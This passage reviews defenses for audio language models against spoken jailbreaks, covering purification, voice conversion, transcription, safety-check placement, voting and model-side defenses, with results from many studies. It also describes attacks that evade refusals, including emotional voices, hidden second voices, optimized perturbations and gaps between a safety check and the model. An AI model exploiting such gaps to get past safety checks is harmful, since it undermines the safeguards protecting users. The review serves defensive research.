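A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into speech by removing the noise in small steps. Purification uses only part of this process. The software adds a limited amount of noise to the incoming recording, and the model then removes it:

noisy recording = √a · recording + √(1 − a) · random noise

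Here a is slightly less than 1. If a is 0.9999, the recording keeps almost all its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation. Because the model was trained on clean speech, it should then generate clean speech rather than restore the perturbation.

Bai and colleagues compared this method with codecs and plain noise by placing each in front of a speaker verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers.

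| Processing | Unattacked recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Added noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% |
| AudioPure (diffusion) | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| DAP (diffusion without added noise) | 1.65% | 28.15% |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.65% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 9.85% |
| DAC | 1.70% | 18.85% |

In a test by Bai and colleagues, AudioPure did no better than plain noise, and nearly all its protection came from the noise it adds before denoising. When they removed the denoising stage, the error rate on attacked recordings rose only from 3.85% to 4.05%. When they kept only the first stage but left out its noise, the rate returned to 69.35%. DAP, which denoises without first adding noise, stopped far fewer attacks.

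If the same holds for audio language models, one step of diffusion would recover about as many refusals as added noise. Jin and colleagues added noise with the same standard deviation, and its effect varied widely between models. The effect of diffusion on refusals remains a prediction, because speaker verification systems don't refuse requests.

The codecs in the table show a similar trade-off. DAC disturbed unattacked recordings least but left the most attacks working, while AcademiCodec did the reverse.

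In AudioPure, the denoising stage barely improved the sound, so sound quality gives little reason to keep it. On PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality that gives about 4.6 to a perfect copy, attacked recordings scored 3.78 without processing, 1.44 after AudioPure and 1.44 after plain noise. The output was about as degraded as if the denoiser had not run. Bai and colleagues then trained one network to choose the noise and another to remove that particular noise, which raised the score to 3.59, with an equal error rate of 5.45% on attacked recordings. They trained the first network to preserve the speaker's identity, so a version for jailbreaks would need a different goal.

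Voice cloning research studies purification as an attack rather than a defense. People can add a perturbation to their own recordings to stop others from cloning their voice. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a cloner could remove it. After purification with AudioPure, one verification system accepted 59.7% of the cloned voices as the real speaker, compared with less than 20% on average without purification. The purified recordings sounded muffled and had noticeable artifacts.

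Purification also made protected and unprotected recordings resemble each other, although both differed from the original speech. It therefore came close to meeting the sameness requirement of normalization but fell somewhat short on preservation. Adding more diffusion steps helped at first, but then began to erase details of the voice and made different recordings sound alike.

To repair this damage, Fan and colleagues added a second diffusion model guided by a transcript. Their software matches each speech sound in the transcript to its place in the recording and looks up the average spectrogram of that sound. The model uses these averages to sharpen the muffled speech. This raised the acceptance rate to 71.1%. A voice assistant would have to get the transcript from a speech recognizer, and a wrong word could steer the model toward the wrong sounds.

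With only a few steps, diffusion leaves speed, pitch and accent alone, since all of them stand out clearly above the added noise.

### Converting the voice

Voice conversion is the first method on the list designed to change who seems to be speaking. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Degrading Voice*, a survey of the field, describe the usual design. Separate networks extract the content of the speech, the speaker's identity and the pitch. The system discards the original identity and substitutes that of a target speaker:

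converted speech = decoder(content of request, pitch of request, identity of target)

Keeping the speaker's identity out of the encoded content is the difficult part, so designers often compress the content into a representation too small to hold anything else.

In this formula the pitch still comes from the request, and in most designs the timing does too. Changing the speaker is therefore not enough to remove panic or anger, which show in melody and rhythm as well as tone. Emotional voice conversion has to change all three. Accent conversion also has to change the speech sounds, such as by making a non-native speaker's vowels sound native. Whisper-to-speech conversion, developed for patients who cannot use their vocal folds, could in principle handle whispered requests, which have no pitch for a simpler processor to correct.

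Codecs, vocoders and mild diffusion processes don't remove a speaker's accent, emotion or apparent age, because they are designed to reproduce these as part of the sound.

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generated harmful requests in voices of different emotions, ages and genders. With the wording unchanged, emotional delivery raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points across four models. The rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones. In earlier work surveyed by Feng and colleagues (2026), synthetic non-native accents got past refusals more often than native ones.

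An attacker can also change the words to match the emotion. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each request in an emotional style, then measured what the wording and the voice each contributed. The table shows the attack success rate over three attempts:

| Version of the request | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, original words | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
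| Typed, emotional words | 8.9% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Spoken plainly, original words | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Spoken plainly, emotional words | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Spoken in varied styles, emotional words | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| The same, with a style chosen for each request | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Perfect conversion to a plain voice would move the attack from the fifth row to the fourth, lowering its success rate by 14.6 points on MERaLiON and 9.4 on Ultravox, but only 1.9 on Qwen2-Audio and 2.6 on Qwen2.5-Omni. In the last row, a small trained network raises the success rate further by picking the style most likely to work. The emotion it picks affects the wording as well as the voice, so the table doesn't show how much of this further increase conversion could undo.

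Some of the researchers behind the 2026 survey had earlier studied emotion without changing the words. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, synthesized 520 harmful requests in one neutral and five emotional styles. They made each emotional version at three intensities and kept the speaker the same, for a total of 8,320 recordings. At least three people had to agree on the emotion of each emotional recording. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful:

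| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Worst other emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% (sad) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% (fearful) |
| SALMONN-7B | 23.7% | 34.2% | 32.2% (happy) |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.5% | 72.9% | 81.0% (disgusted) |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 64.0% | 71.8% (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 17.5% | 16.4% (sad) |
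| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 8.0% (angry) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.1% (disgusted or happy) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.8% (disgusted) |

Making every voice neutral would lower the rate of harmful answers by at most about 8 percentage points on any of these models, and by less than 2 on half of them. On SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT, neutral speech drew harmful answers most often. SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 22.3% of requests spoken in an angry voice, so converting that voice to a neutral one would raise the rate by about 12 points.

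These effects are smaller than those in *StyleBreak*, although both studies used the same speech synthesizer and drew requests from AdvBench. They used different judges and reference recordings, and the table from Li and colleagues reports results for three attempts rather than one. These differences make it hard to predict how much conversion would help a model that neither study tested.

The choice of target voice could matter as much as the conversion. Li and colleagues suggest that models are generally more robust to higher-pitched voices. But speech systems also tend to understand children less well, so if a defense converted every speaker to a child's voice, some of its apparent safety might come from errors in recognizing the requests.

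Conversion also works least reliably on the recordings an attacker is likely to send. In their survey, Song and colleagues attribute this to training on clean speech. Noise, echoes and small perturbations can make a converter distort the words, and some perturbations are optimized to change the content of its output. A designer would probably need to remove noise before conversion and could not assume that the converter is harder to attack than the model behind it.

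No published study appears to have measured how often an audio language model refuses requests after voice conversion. Feng and colleagues' recordings for the emotion study would suit such a test, because every emotional request has a neutral counterpart from the same speaker. Researchers could convert the angry recordings to neutral speech and check whether the model responds to them as it does to the neutral originals. On Typhoon-audio the difference is nearly 8 points, or about 40 of the 520 requests, which should be large enough to detect a converter that works well.

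### Transcribing the request

Transcription removes every difference in sound, as long as the recognizer gets the words right. The system can pass on the text or have a synthetic voice read it. A synthetic voice is useful where a service accepts only audio, but the designer again has to choose a voice, one where the model refuses harmful requests spoken in it.

The strongest evidence for transcription comes from Djanibekov and colleagues. Their optimized perturbations got harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio on 79.5% of recordings and from LLaMA-Omni on 91.7%. When they typed the same questions into the underlying language models, they got no harmful answers. But they typed the correct words, and a speech recognizer would have made mistakes on the attacked recordings, as Whisper did in their tests.

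Speech recognizers are also vulnerable to optimized perturbations. The attack by Prescott and colleagues raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46% with changes of at most 0.001 of full scale, and to 95.52% with changes of up to 0.02. An attacker who garbles their own request this way gains little, since the language model receives nonsense. But someone who plays such a sound near another person's phone could make that person's assistant useless.

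Errors occur without an attack too. The requests in the emotion study average about 12 words. At a word error rate of 5.25%, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 12 words would be

1 − (1 − 0.0525)^12 ≈ 0.48

Errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so the real share of affected requests is lower. Larger recognizers also make fewer mistakes than the small version of Whisper in this test. Still, one misrecognized word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse.

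Even a perfect transcript does not always make a model safer. In the emotion study, five of the ten models gave fewer harmful answers to typed requests than to neutral speech, and the other five gave more. SALMONN-13B's rate of harmful answers was about 24 points lower with typed requests, while DeSTA2.5-Audio's rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. In *StyleBreak*, Ultravox gave harmful answers to 9.6% of emotionally worded requests when they were typed and 5.4% when they were spoken plainly, so converting the voice would have worked better for that model than transcribing it.

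As those emotionally worded requests show, the main limit of transcription is that it passes on whatever the attacker put into the words. Besides the fiction framing described earlier, the 2026 tests by Feng and colleagues included jailbreak instructions read aloud, which succeeded on 17.6% of requests, and harmful requests buried in harmless material, which succeeded on 16.5%. An accurate transcript would contain all of these tricks. Unless the system also translated the request, the transcript would keep it in its original language, which could be one in which the model has had little safety training.

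Some optimized sounds may also carry words. Gupta and colleagues found that when they did not limit the size of the perturbation, it encoded a snippet of first-person speech with negative or sinister language. A recognizer that picked up this snippet would write it into the transcript.

Transcription may even strengthen attacks that depend on wording. In the *AudioJailbreak* tests, established text jailbreaks succeeded 42.7% of the time on average against text-only language models, but only 9.1% of the time when a synthetic voice read them to models that process audio directly. Most remained effective against systems that transcribe speech first. Direct audio processing seems to weaken these jailbreaks, perhaps because the models follow long spoken instructions less well. Transcription turns the jailbreaks back into text, the form they were designed for.

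## Placing the step before the model or before the safety check

A service that transcribes a request can use the transcript only for a safety check and let the audio language model answer the original recording. The output of every processor described so far can likewise go to the model or only to the safety check, and this choice affects how many refusals the processor can recover.

### Three arrangements

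If the normalized audio goes only to the model, the defense relies on the model's own refusal training, with no separate safety check. Normalization is meant to put harmful requests into a form the model already refuses. Any damage it does to the speech affects every user.

If only the safety check receives the normalized audio, the model still hears the original recording, including the speaker's tone and emphasis. The processing can then be much harsher, because a check for harmful requests can rely mostly on the words. But if the check lets a request through, the recording that reaches the model still contains any edits that weaken refusal.

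If the safety check and the model receive the same normalized audio, the normalized request has to get past both the check and the model's own refusal. The drawback is that normalization alters every user's speech.

### When the check and the model receive different sounds

Normalizing audio only for the safety check creates a weakness that the other two arrangements avoid, because the check and the model receive different signals. This matters little when the words reveal the danger. A harmful request at double speed has the same words after correction, so the check can block it. But if normalization removes the harmful part, the check can miss it while the model still receives it.

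Two attacks described earlier would exploit this. Wang and colleagues hid a harmful instruction in a second voice. If a denoiser deleted that voice, the check would judge a harmless request while the model received both voices. Sadasivan and colleagues controlled Qwen2-Audio's output with a sound that contained no speech. If a codec disabled that sound, the check would miss it, but the model would still receive the working version. More thorough removal would make both attacks harder for the check to detect.

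A service can also create the reverse mismatch by normalizing the sound for the model but running its check on the original. In tests by Djanibekov and colleagues, a perturbation turned "bomb" into "van" in the transcript. The check might pass such a request, and a denoiser might then restore "bomb" for the model.

Even without normalization, a safety check may examine different words from the ones the model acted on. OpenAI warns developers that a separate speech recognizer produces the transcripts in its real-time service, and that they are only "a rough guide" to how the voice model interpreted the audio. The transcript may also arrive after the response has begun, so a developer who checks transcripts has to hold back the answer until the check finishes. Developers can also retrieve the user's audio after noise cancellation and run a check on that, but the check and the model may still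 interpret the same sound differently.

### A check and a cautionary prompt on ten models

In their May 2026 test, Feng and colleagues measured two defenses that do not normalize the input. VoiceShield, a safety check built on Whisper, judged each recording as the attacker had sent it, and a blocked request got a fixed refusal without reaching the model. The other defense was a cautionary system prompt instructing the model to answer harmless requests normally, including educational or fictional ones on sensitive topics, and to refuse practical help with anything harmful.

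The table shows averages over the ten models. The first six rows give attack success rates, and the last gives the benign refusal rate.

| Requests | No defense | VoiceShield | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Signal edits, 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Changed voice or language, 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Jailbreak instructions read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
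| Fictional framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped almost all the jailbreak instructions read aloud but few of the attacks that changed the sound. One reason is that those attacks had 20 attempts and needed only one version to pass the check and draw a harmful answer. Language probably also matters in the changed-voice attack, since only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English and the rest were in nine other languages. A processor that standardized the voice would not have changed the language.

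The drop from 45.8% to 44.1% may not be a real effect. On three models, including Qwen3-Omni, the changed-voice attack succeeded one or two percentage points more often with VoiceShield than without it. A check that only blocks requests cannot cause extra harmful answers, so those differences must come from variation between runs.

Perfect normalization for the model would have brought the rate for signal-edited speech back to 7.1%, the rate for plain speech. VoiceShield left it 11.8 points higher than that, and the cautionary prompt brought it 4.9 points lower. The prompt can do better than perfect normalization because it makes the model more cautious about all requests, while normalization only restores the model's usual behavior.

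That caution added 29 refusals per 100 harmless requests. Normalization would avoid these refusals if it left the words intact. The harmless requests in this test can touch on subjects such as drugs, violence and fraud, so the prompt would probably cause fewer refusals of everyday questions. The increase in refusals also varied between models. On MiDashengLM, the prompt cut the success rate of signal edits from 37% to 7%, while benign refusals rose from 5% to 14%. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut the success rate from 62% to 1%, but benign refusals rose from 6% to 53%.

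The same figures give a rough idea of how much the placement of a perfect processor would matter:

| Arrangement | Success of signal edits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization, VoiceShield on the edited sound | 18.9% | Measured |
| Normalized sound to VoiceShield only | About 14% | Estimate |
| Normalized sound to the model only, no check | 7.1% | Measured on plain speech |
| Normalized sound to both | 4.4% | Measured on plain speech |

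The estimate assumes that VoiceShield would catch the same share of successful requests as it did on plain speech, where it cut the success rate by 38%, from 7.1% to 4.4%. Reducing 22.3% by 38% gives 13.8%. The true figure could be lower, because requests that succeed only after editing may be more obviously harmful and easier to catch. Normalizing for the check would help because all 20 versions would get the same verdict, so the attacker could not keep trying until one passed. But with this check, most of the gain comes from normalizing what the model receives, so a service that normalized only for the check would miss much of the benefit.

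### Comparing transcripts before and after processing

A service can also use a processor to detect tampering. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, did this for speech recognizers, years before most work on spoken jailbreaks. Their system transcribes a recording, processes it, transcribes it again, and compares the two transcripts:

difference = character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other / length of the longer transcript

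The system flags a recording if processing changes its transcript by more than a set threshold. Mild processing can break an optimized perturbation, but it should barely change the transcript of a recording without one.

In one example, a speaker said "this is no place for you", and a perturbation made the recognizer output "hey google". Processing the audio restored the original sentence in the transcript. In another, the attacker had prepared the perturbation for playback in a room, and processing turned the false command into nonsense. Although this did not recover the speaker's words, the transcripts from before and after processing still differed enough to reveal the attack. Detection is therefore easier than normalization, because processing only has to disrupt the perturbation.

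Hussain and colleagues tested five kinds of processing, including down-sampling, filtering, and rebuilding the sound from a mel spectrogram, on 100 recordings. Against attackers who did not know about the defense, it classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly when the attack forced a chosen phrase. Accuracy was 83% to 92% when the attack garbled the words with a single perturbation reused on every recording. The garbled transcripts were already closer to the original speech than the forced phrases were, so processing changed them less.

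Comparing transcripts from before and after correction is poorly suited to detecting jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can change the model's answer without changing the transcript. With ordinary edits, the two transcripts would be nearly identical, since Whisper transcribed the edited recordings from Feng and colleagues almost perfectly. Even an optimized perturbation that changed "bomb" to "van" would alter only four characters, or about 7% of a 60-character request, and an ordinary recognition error could produce the same difference.

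Comparing the model's answers would suit jailbreaks better. If the model answers the original recording but refuses the normalized copy, the sound has probably affected the refusal, and the service can refuse the request. An attack would then have to work on both versions. With perfect normalization, its success rate could not exceed 7.1% in the test by Feng and colleagues, the same limit as when the model receives only normalized sound. Users with harmless requests would still get an answer to their original recording, with its tone intact, unless the model refused either version. Refusals of harmless requests could therefore rise but not fall. Hussain and colleagues compared transcripts, not answers, so their accuracy figures do not apply to this design.

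### Voting over several copies

A service can make several processed copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and follow the majority verdict. This is a form of randomized smoothing, a defense first developed for classifiers. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, noisy copies of the attacked recording are statistically almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so the majority verdict should usually be the same too.

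Voting strengthens whichever outcome is more common. If the model refuses each noisy copy independently with probability 0.8, the chance that it refuses at least five of nine copies is 98%. If that probability is 0.4, the chance of a majority refusal is only 27%. Voting therefore makes refusal less likely for requests that the model usually answers, and noise that weakens refusal could increase the number of such requests.

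Unlike normalization, voting could also help against an attacker who keeps resending the same request. A recording that works again 15% of the time, the average Hughes and colleagues measured, would succeed in a majority of nine independent runs only about 0.6% of the time. But an attacker could search for the few recordings that work most of the time.

Adding noise alone would not undo an ordinary edit such as a raised pitch, which would remain in all nine copies. A service could give each copy a different pitch and speed, so that an attack would have to work across several settings, but the voting studies described here tested only added noise.

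*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted voting to models that write free-form answers. It runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies of it, converts the ten answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and sorts them into two groups. It then returns the answer closest to the center of the larger group. If seven answers are refusals and three are harmful, the user should get a refusal.

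The method is described for both images and audio but was tested only on images. The tests paired typed harmful requests with a perturbed image, and voting reduced the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. This shows that the method can work on a model that accepts more than text, but not how many refusals it would recover when requests are spoken.

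Voting on transcripts is harder because a sentence can be mistranscribed in many ways. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, which left no majority. They voted word by word instead. If three transcripts read "change a light bulb", "change the white bulb" and "range the light bulb", each contains an error, but choosing the most common word in each position gives "change the light bulb".

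On clean recordings, Olivier and Raj's DeepSpeech2 recognizer had a word error rate of 9.7%. Strong noise raised this to 63%. Voting on whole sentences across 100 copies gave 69%, and voting word by word across 16 gave 50%. After they trained the recognizer on noisy speech, the rate was 16% without voting and 12% with it. Word-by-word voting therefore helped somewhat, but training on noisy speech helped far more. Voting is easier for a safety check because it has only two possible verdicts, so an odd number of copies always produces a majority.

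### Defenses that act on the model

*ALMGuard* proposes adding a protective pattern to the mel spectrogram of the input. Jin and colleagues optimized one fixed pattern per model to make that model refuse harmful requests, using 50 recordings and three kinds of attack. They add the pattern to only 48 of the 128 frequency bands, chosen because small changes there strongly affect refusal but have little effect on transcription. Averaged over six attacks and four models, the pattern lowered the attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%, while random noise lowered it to 25.4%. The pattern also lowered the success rate of an optimized prefix that was not used in designing it, from 29.3% to 1.9%. Persuasive wording still succeeded 36.0% of the time, down from 41.2%. Random noise did better in some cases. Against AdvWave on Lyra-Base, for example, it left a success rate of 0.2%, compared with 10.6%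 for the protective pattern. Because the pattern pushes the model toward refusal and does not standardize the speech, a service could in principle use it after normalization.

Djanibekov and colleagues proposed activation patching, which repairs the model's internal activity instead of the whole recording. They find the artificial neurons whose activity changes most under a perturbation and replace that activity with values from a clean version of the same request. This prevented harmful answers to up to 99% of attacked recordings on Qwen2-Audio. But the clean values in that test came from the original recording before the attack, which a real service would not have. A service would have to use a denoised copy, which Djanibekov and colleagues tried only on harmless tasks, so the 99% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Denoising alone did just as well on the same attacks, so patching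 is preferable only if it preserves more of the model's usefulness.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues alternated between training the model to refuse harmful spoken questions with newly computed perturbations and training it to answer harmless questions. They used 4 hours of harmful speech and 150 hours of harmless speech. Under the strongest attack, the larger of their two models gave safe answers to 71.2% of 66 test questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training and 12.1% without any. The smaller model reached 33.3% at best. They computed the attacks against the trained models themselves, which is a harder test than most of the processors above have faced. Their automated judge caught only 65% of the answers that people considered unsafe, so the true safety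 rates are probably lower. The same approach could use recordings with altered speed or pitch, but their experiments covered only optimized perturbations.

### Noise reduction in commercial services

OpenAI's real-time service includes noise reduction, which is off by default and which OpenAI does not present as a safety measure. Developers who turn it on must choose either a near-field setting, for microphones such as those in headphones, or a far-field setting, for laptops and conference rooms. An AI-written answer on Microsoft's support site describes the same two settings in the Azure version, but this is weak evidence of how that product works.

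The filter could in principle weaken some optimized perturbations, but it would not correct speed or pitch. It would also be unreliable as a defense in its present form because the developer controls the setting, so someone attacking the model through their own developer account could leave the filter off.

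## What the processing costs in comprehension, tone of voice and delay

Nearly everyone who uses a voice service makes harmless requests, so they gain nothing from normalization but still experience its drawbacks. The most basic is that the model may understand them less well.

### Wrong words and worse answers

Jin and colleagues tested this with the same settings they used against attacks. Two models transcribed 500 clips from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, and responded to 800 speech samples from AIR-Bench-Chat, a benchmark of open-ended questions about audio. The language model DeepSeek-V3 scored the responses from 1 to 10.

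| Processing | Qwen2-Audio, word error rate | Qwen2-Audio, answer quality | Lyra-Base, word error rate | Lyra-Base, answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.85% | 6.25 | 9.03% | 2.81 |
| Added noise | 12.14% | 5.65 | 10.99% | 2.86 |
| Smoothing | 8.72% | 5.55 | 9.23% | 2.81 |
| Down-sampling | 7.85% | 5.85 | 9.10% | 2.83 |
| Protective pattern | 8.70% | 5.69 | 7.87% | 2.96 |

Adding noise to a 12-word request to Qwen2-Audio would raise the average number of word errors from about 0.8 to 1.5. Smoothing caused about a third as many extra errors, yet it lowered answer quality at least as much as noise did. Measuring only word error rate would therefore have underestimated the harm from smoothing. Answer quality barely fell for Lyra-Base, but its answers were poor to begin with.

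The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are more encouraging, because it scored highest of the four models without a defense. The three simple methods sharply reduced the success of both AdvWave attacks on this model while barely changing its answer quality, which was 7.26 without processing and between 7.23 and 7.28 with each method. LLaMA-Omni's score fell from 4.95 to 4.67 with added noise and hardly changed with the other two methods. The protective pattern lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score more, to 6.02, because Jin and colleagues had to spread the pattern over all 128 frequency bands to make it work on that model.

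Djanibekov and colleagues ran similar tests on Qwen2-Audio, using an easier and a harder set of LibriSpeech recordings:

| Processing | Word error rate, easier set | Word error rate, harder set | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| White noise, about 0.02 of full scale | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| White noise, about 0.06 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
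| White noise, about 0.10 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Patching 5% of the language model's neurons | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

Denoising raised the number of errors by about 30% on both sets. Even the weakest white noise made errors 2.7 times as common on the easier set and four times as common on the harder one.

Patching preserved answer quality because the model still received the original recording and used the denoised copy only to repair part of its internal activity.

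The two studies report different error rates for unprocessed speech on the same model, 6.85% and 2.64%, so their figures for processed speech aren't comparable either. Within each study, though, added noise worsened transcription more than the other kinds of processing did.

The increase is less than one percentage point, but it applies to every request. If 1,000 people each spoke 12 words and one of them was an attacker, denoising would add about 91 errors to the 12,000 words (0.76%) and prevent at most one harmful answer. Many of those errors would be harmless, such as "a" for "the". Whether denoising is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how serious the prevented answer would be.

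### Why cleaner sound can be harder to recognize

These losses came from tests on mostly clear speech, where a denoiser has little to remove. On noisy recordings, denoising often helped older speech recognizers enough to make up for the losses, but it makes many recent ones perform worse.

*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared speech recognizers with 20 human listeners, using 30 noisy recordings and five speech enhancement networks to clean them. The noise ranged from 10 decibels weaker than the speech to 2.5 decibels stronger. The table gives word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate) for two of the networks: NCSN++M, which estimates the clean speech directly, and SGMSE+, a diffusion model that generates it.

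| Listener | Clean speech | Noisy speech | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |

The enhancement network NCSN++M raised the accuracy of QuartzNet, a small recognizer, by 13 points. Whisper and Parakeet, which were trained on huge and varied collections, did better with the noise left in, whichever of the five networks cleaned the audio, and so did people. SGMSE+ gave the worst accuracy for every listener in the table, although its output scored highest on an automatic estimate of sound quality. A designer who relied on that estimate could therefore choose the enhancer that makes speech hardest to recognize.

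The Whisper result matters here because Qwen2-Audio and several other audio language models use its encoder. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence from 500 mock medical consultations with added background noise, short bursts such as beeps and door slams, or white noise, each at three strengths. It compares transcripts made with and without MetricGAN+, a denoiser trained to score well on measures of sound quality. Two of the four systems tested resemble the models in this field. Gemini 2.0 Flash takes audio directly, and Parrotlet-a, built by the researchers' employer, EkaCare, connects Whisper's encoder to a language model through a projector.

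Denoising increased the error rate for every system in every condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With background noise 10 decibels below the speech, denoising raised Whisper's error rate from 8.82% to 25.83%, Gemini's from 7.34% to 12.32%, and Parrotlet-a's from 4.22% to 9.24%. Even on recordings with no added noise, it raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The largest increases were Gemini's under strong white noise. Chondhekar and colleagues tested only one denoiser, so the size of the increases may be specific to that one, but their direction matches the results for the five other networks.

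Software that separates sounds can have the same effect. Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, used a model called SAM-Audio to isolate speech from noise. Its output was closer to the clean original for 72% of English recordings, but the error rate of a small version of Whisper rose from 10.53% to 21.66%. On Bengali videos from YouTube, the rate for the largest version rose from 65.83% to 77.35%. Some of their other results are hard to interpret. On the unprocessed English recordings, the largest version made more errors than there were words, which suggests a problem with the test.

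Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*, worked out why this happens. They split the output of an enhancement network into three parts:

enhanced speech = target speech + leftover noise + artifacts

Leftover noise is any error that a mixture of the original speech and noise could produce. Artifacts are all other errors, such as the brief artificial tones that some denoisers add. A recognizer trained on noisy recordings has learned to ignore noise, but those recordings rarely contain artifacts. An enhancer can therefore remove noise that the recognizer could handle and add artifacts that it can't.

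To test this, Iwamoto and colleagues scaled the two kinds of error separately and passed the results to a recognizer trained on noisy, echoing speech. Reducing the artifacts greatly improved recognition, while changing the amount of leftover noise made little difference. They also found that adding some of the original recording back to the enhanced one improved recognition on both simulated and real recordings. This puts noise back in, but the artifacts then make up a smaller share of the total.

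Adding back some of the original recording weakens the defense because it also restores some of the perturbation. Suppose a denoiser removes an optimized perturbation completely, and the service then adds back the original recording at half strength. The mixture contains 1.5 parts speech and 0.5 parts perturbation, so the perturbation is only 9.5 decibels weaker relative to the speech than before. In the tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, gating that reduced quiet cells by 12 decibels never stopped the attack. Mixing in the original is useless after pitch or speed correction, because the original and corrected versions would sound like two people talking over each other.

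Enhancers that generate new speech can also produce fluent speech with altered words or a different speaker's voice, which *AuraSE* (2026), a paper on one such system, calls hallucination. According to *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement* (2026), this happens when the sound is ambiguous and the network's predictions about language override it. For example, the network might turn a mumbled "can't" into a clear "can". The model that receives the audio then has no reason to ask the speaker to repeat the word, as it would if the word were still muffled.

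Enhancement does still help in some cases. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that conventional enhancement improved some recognizers. A network that cleaned the waveform before it was converted to discrete codes consistently reduced errors, while another sometimes increased them. Overlapping speech is the most promising case. In *Frontend-Assisted Large Audio-Language Models for SLT2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), processing the sound first helped more in conversations with more overlap, though the model occasionally repeated output or made timing errors, possibly because the processing distorted the sound. Billa's finding that background chatter hurt audio language models more than it hurt a good recognizer also suggests that separating voices would help. Enhancement seems most useful when it does something the model can't, and separating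 voices is more likely to meet that condition than removing fan noise.

### Tone of voice, other people and other sounds

Some losses would not show up in a transcript. If a frightened caller spoke at six syllables per second with a pitch of 260 Hz, a processor with targets of four syllables per second and 150 Hz would deliver the same words at a calm pace in a much lower voice. The model could no longer tell from the speed or average pitch that the caller was frightened. Sarcasm is just as easily lost, since "great, another delay" sounds like sincere praise without the drawl and falling pitch.

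Research on hiding speakers' identities offers the best measurements of this loss, because it converts voices in much the way a strong normalizer would. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, converted every speaker to one fixed voice while the person was still talking. The word error rate rose from 1.83% to 4.31%. To measure emotion, they followed *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), which uses a classifier and averages its success over the emotions in the test:

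average recall = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄) / 4

Each R is the share of recordings with one emotion that the classifier recognizes, so guessing would score 25%. The score fell from 70% on original speech to 44% after conversion. Conversion therefore removed 26 of the 45 points above chance, or nearly 60%. Some of the drop may come from artifacts that confused the classifier, in which case a listener would still hear more of the emotion than the classifier detected.

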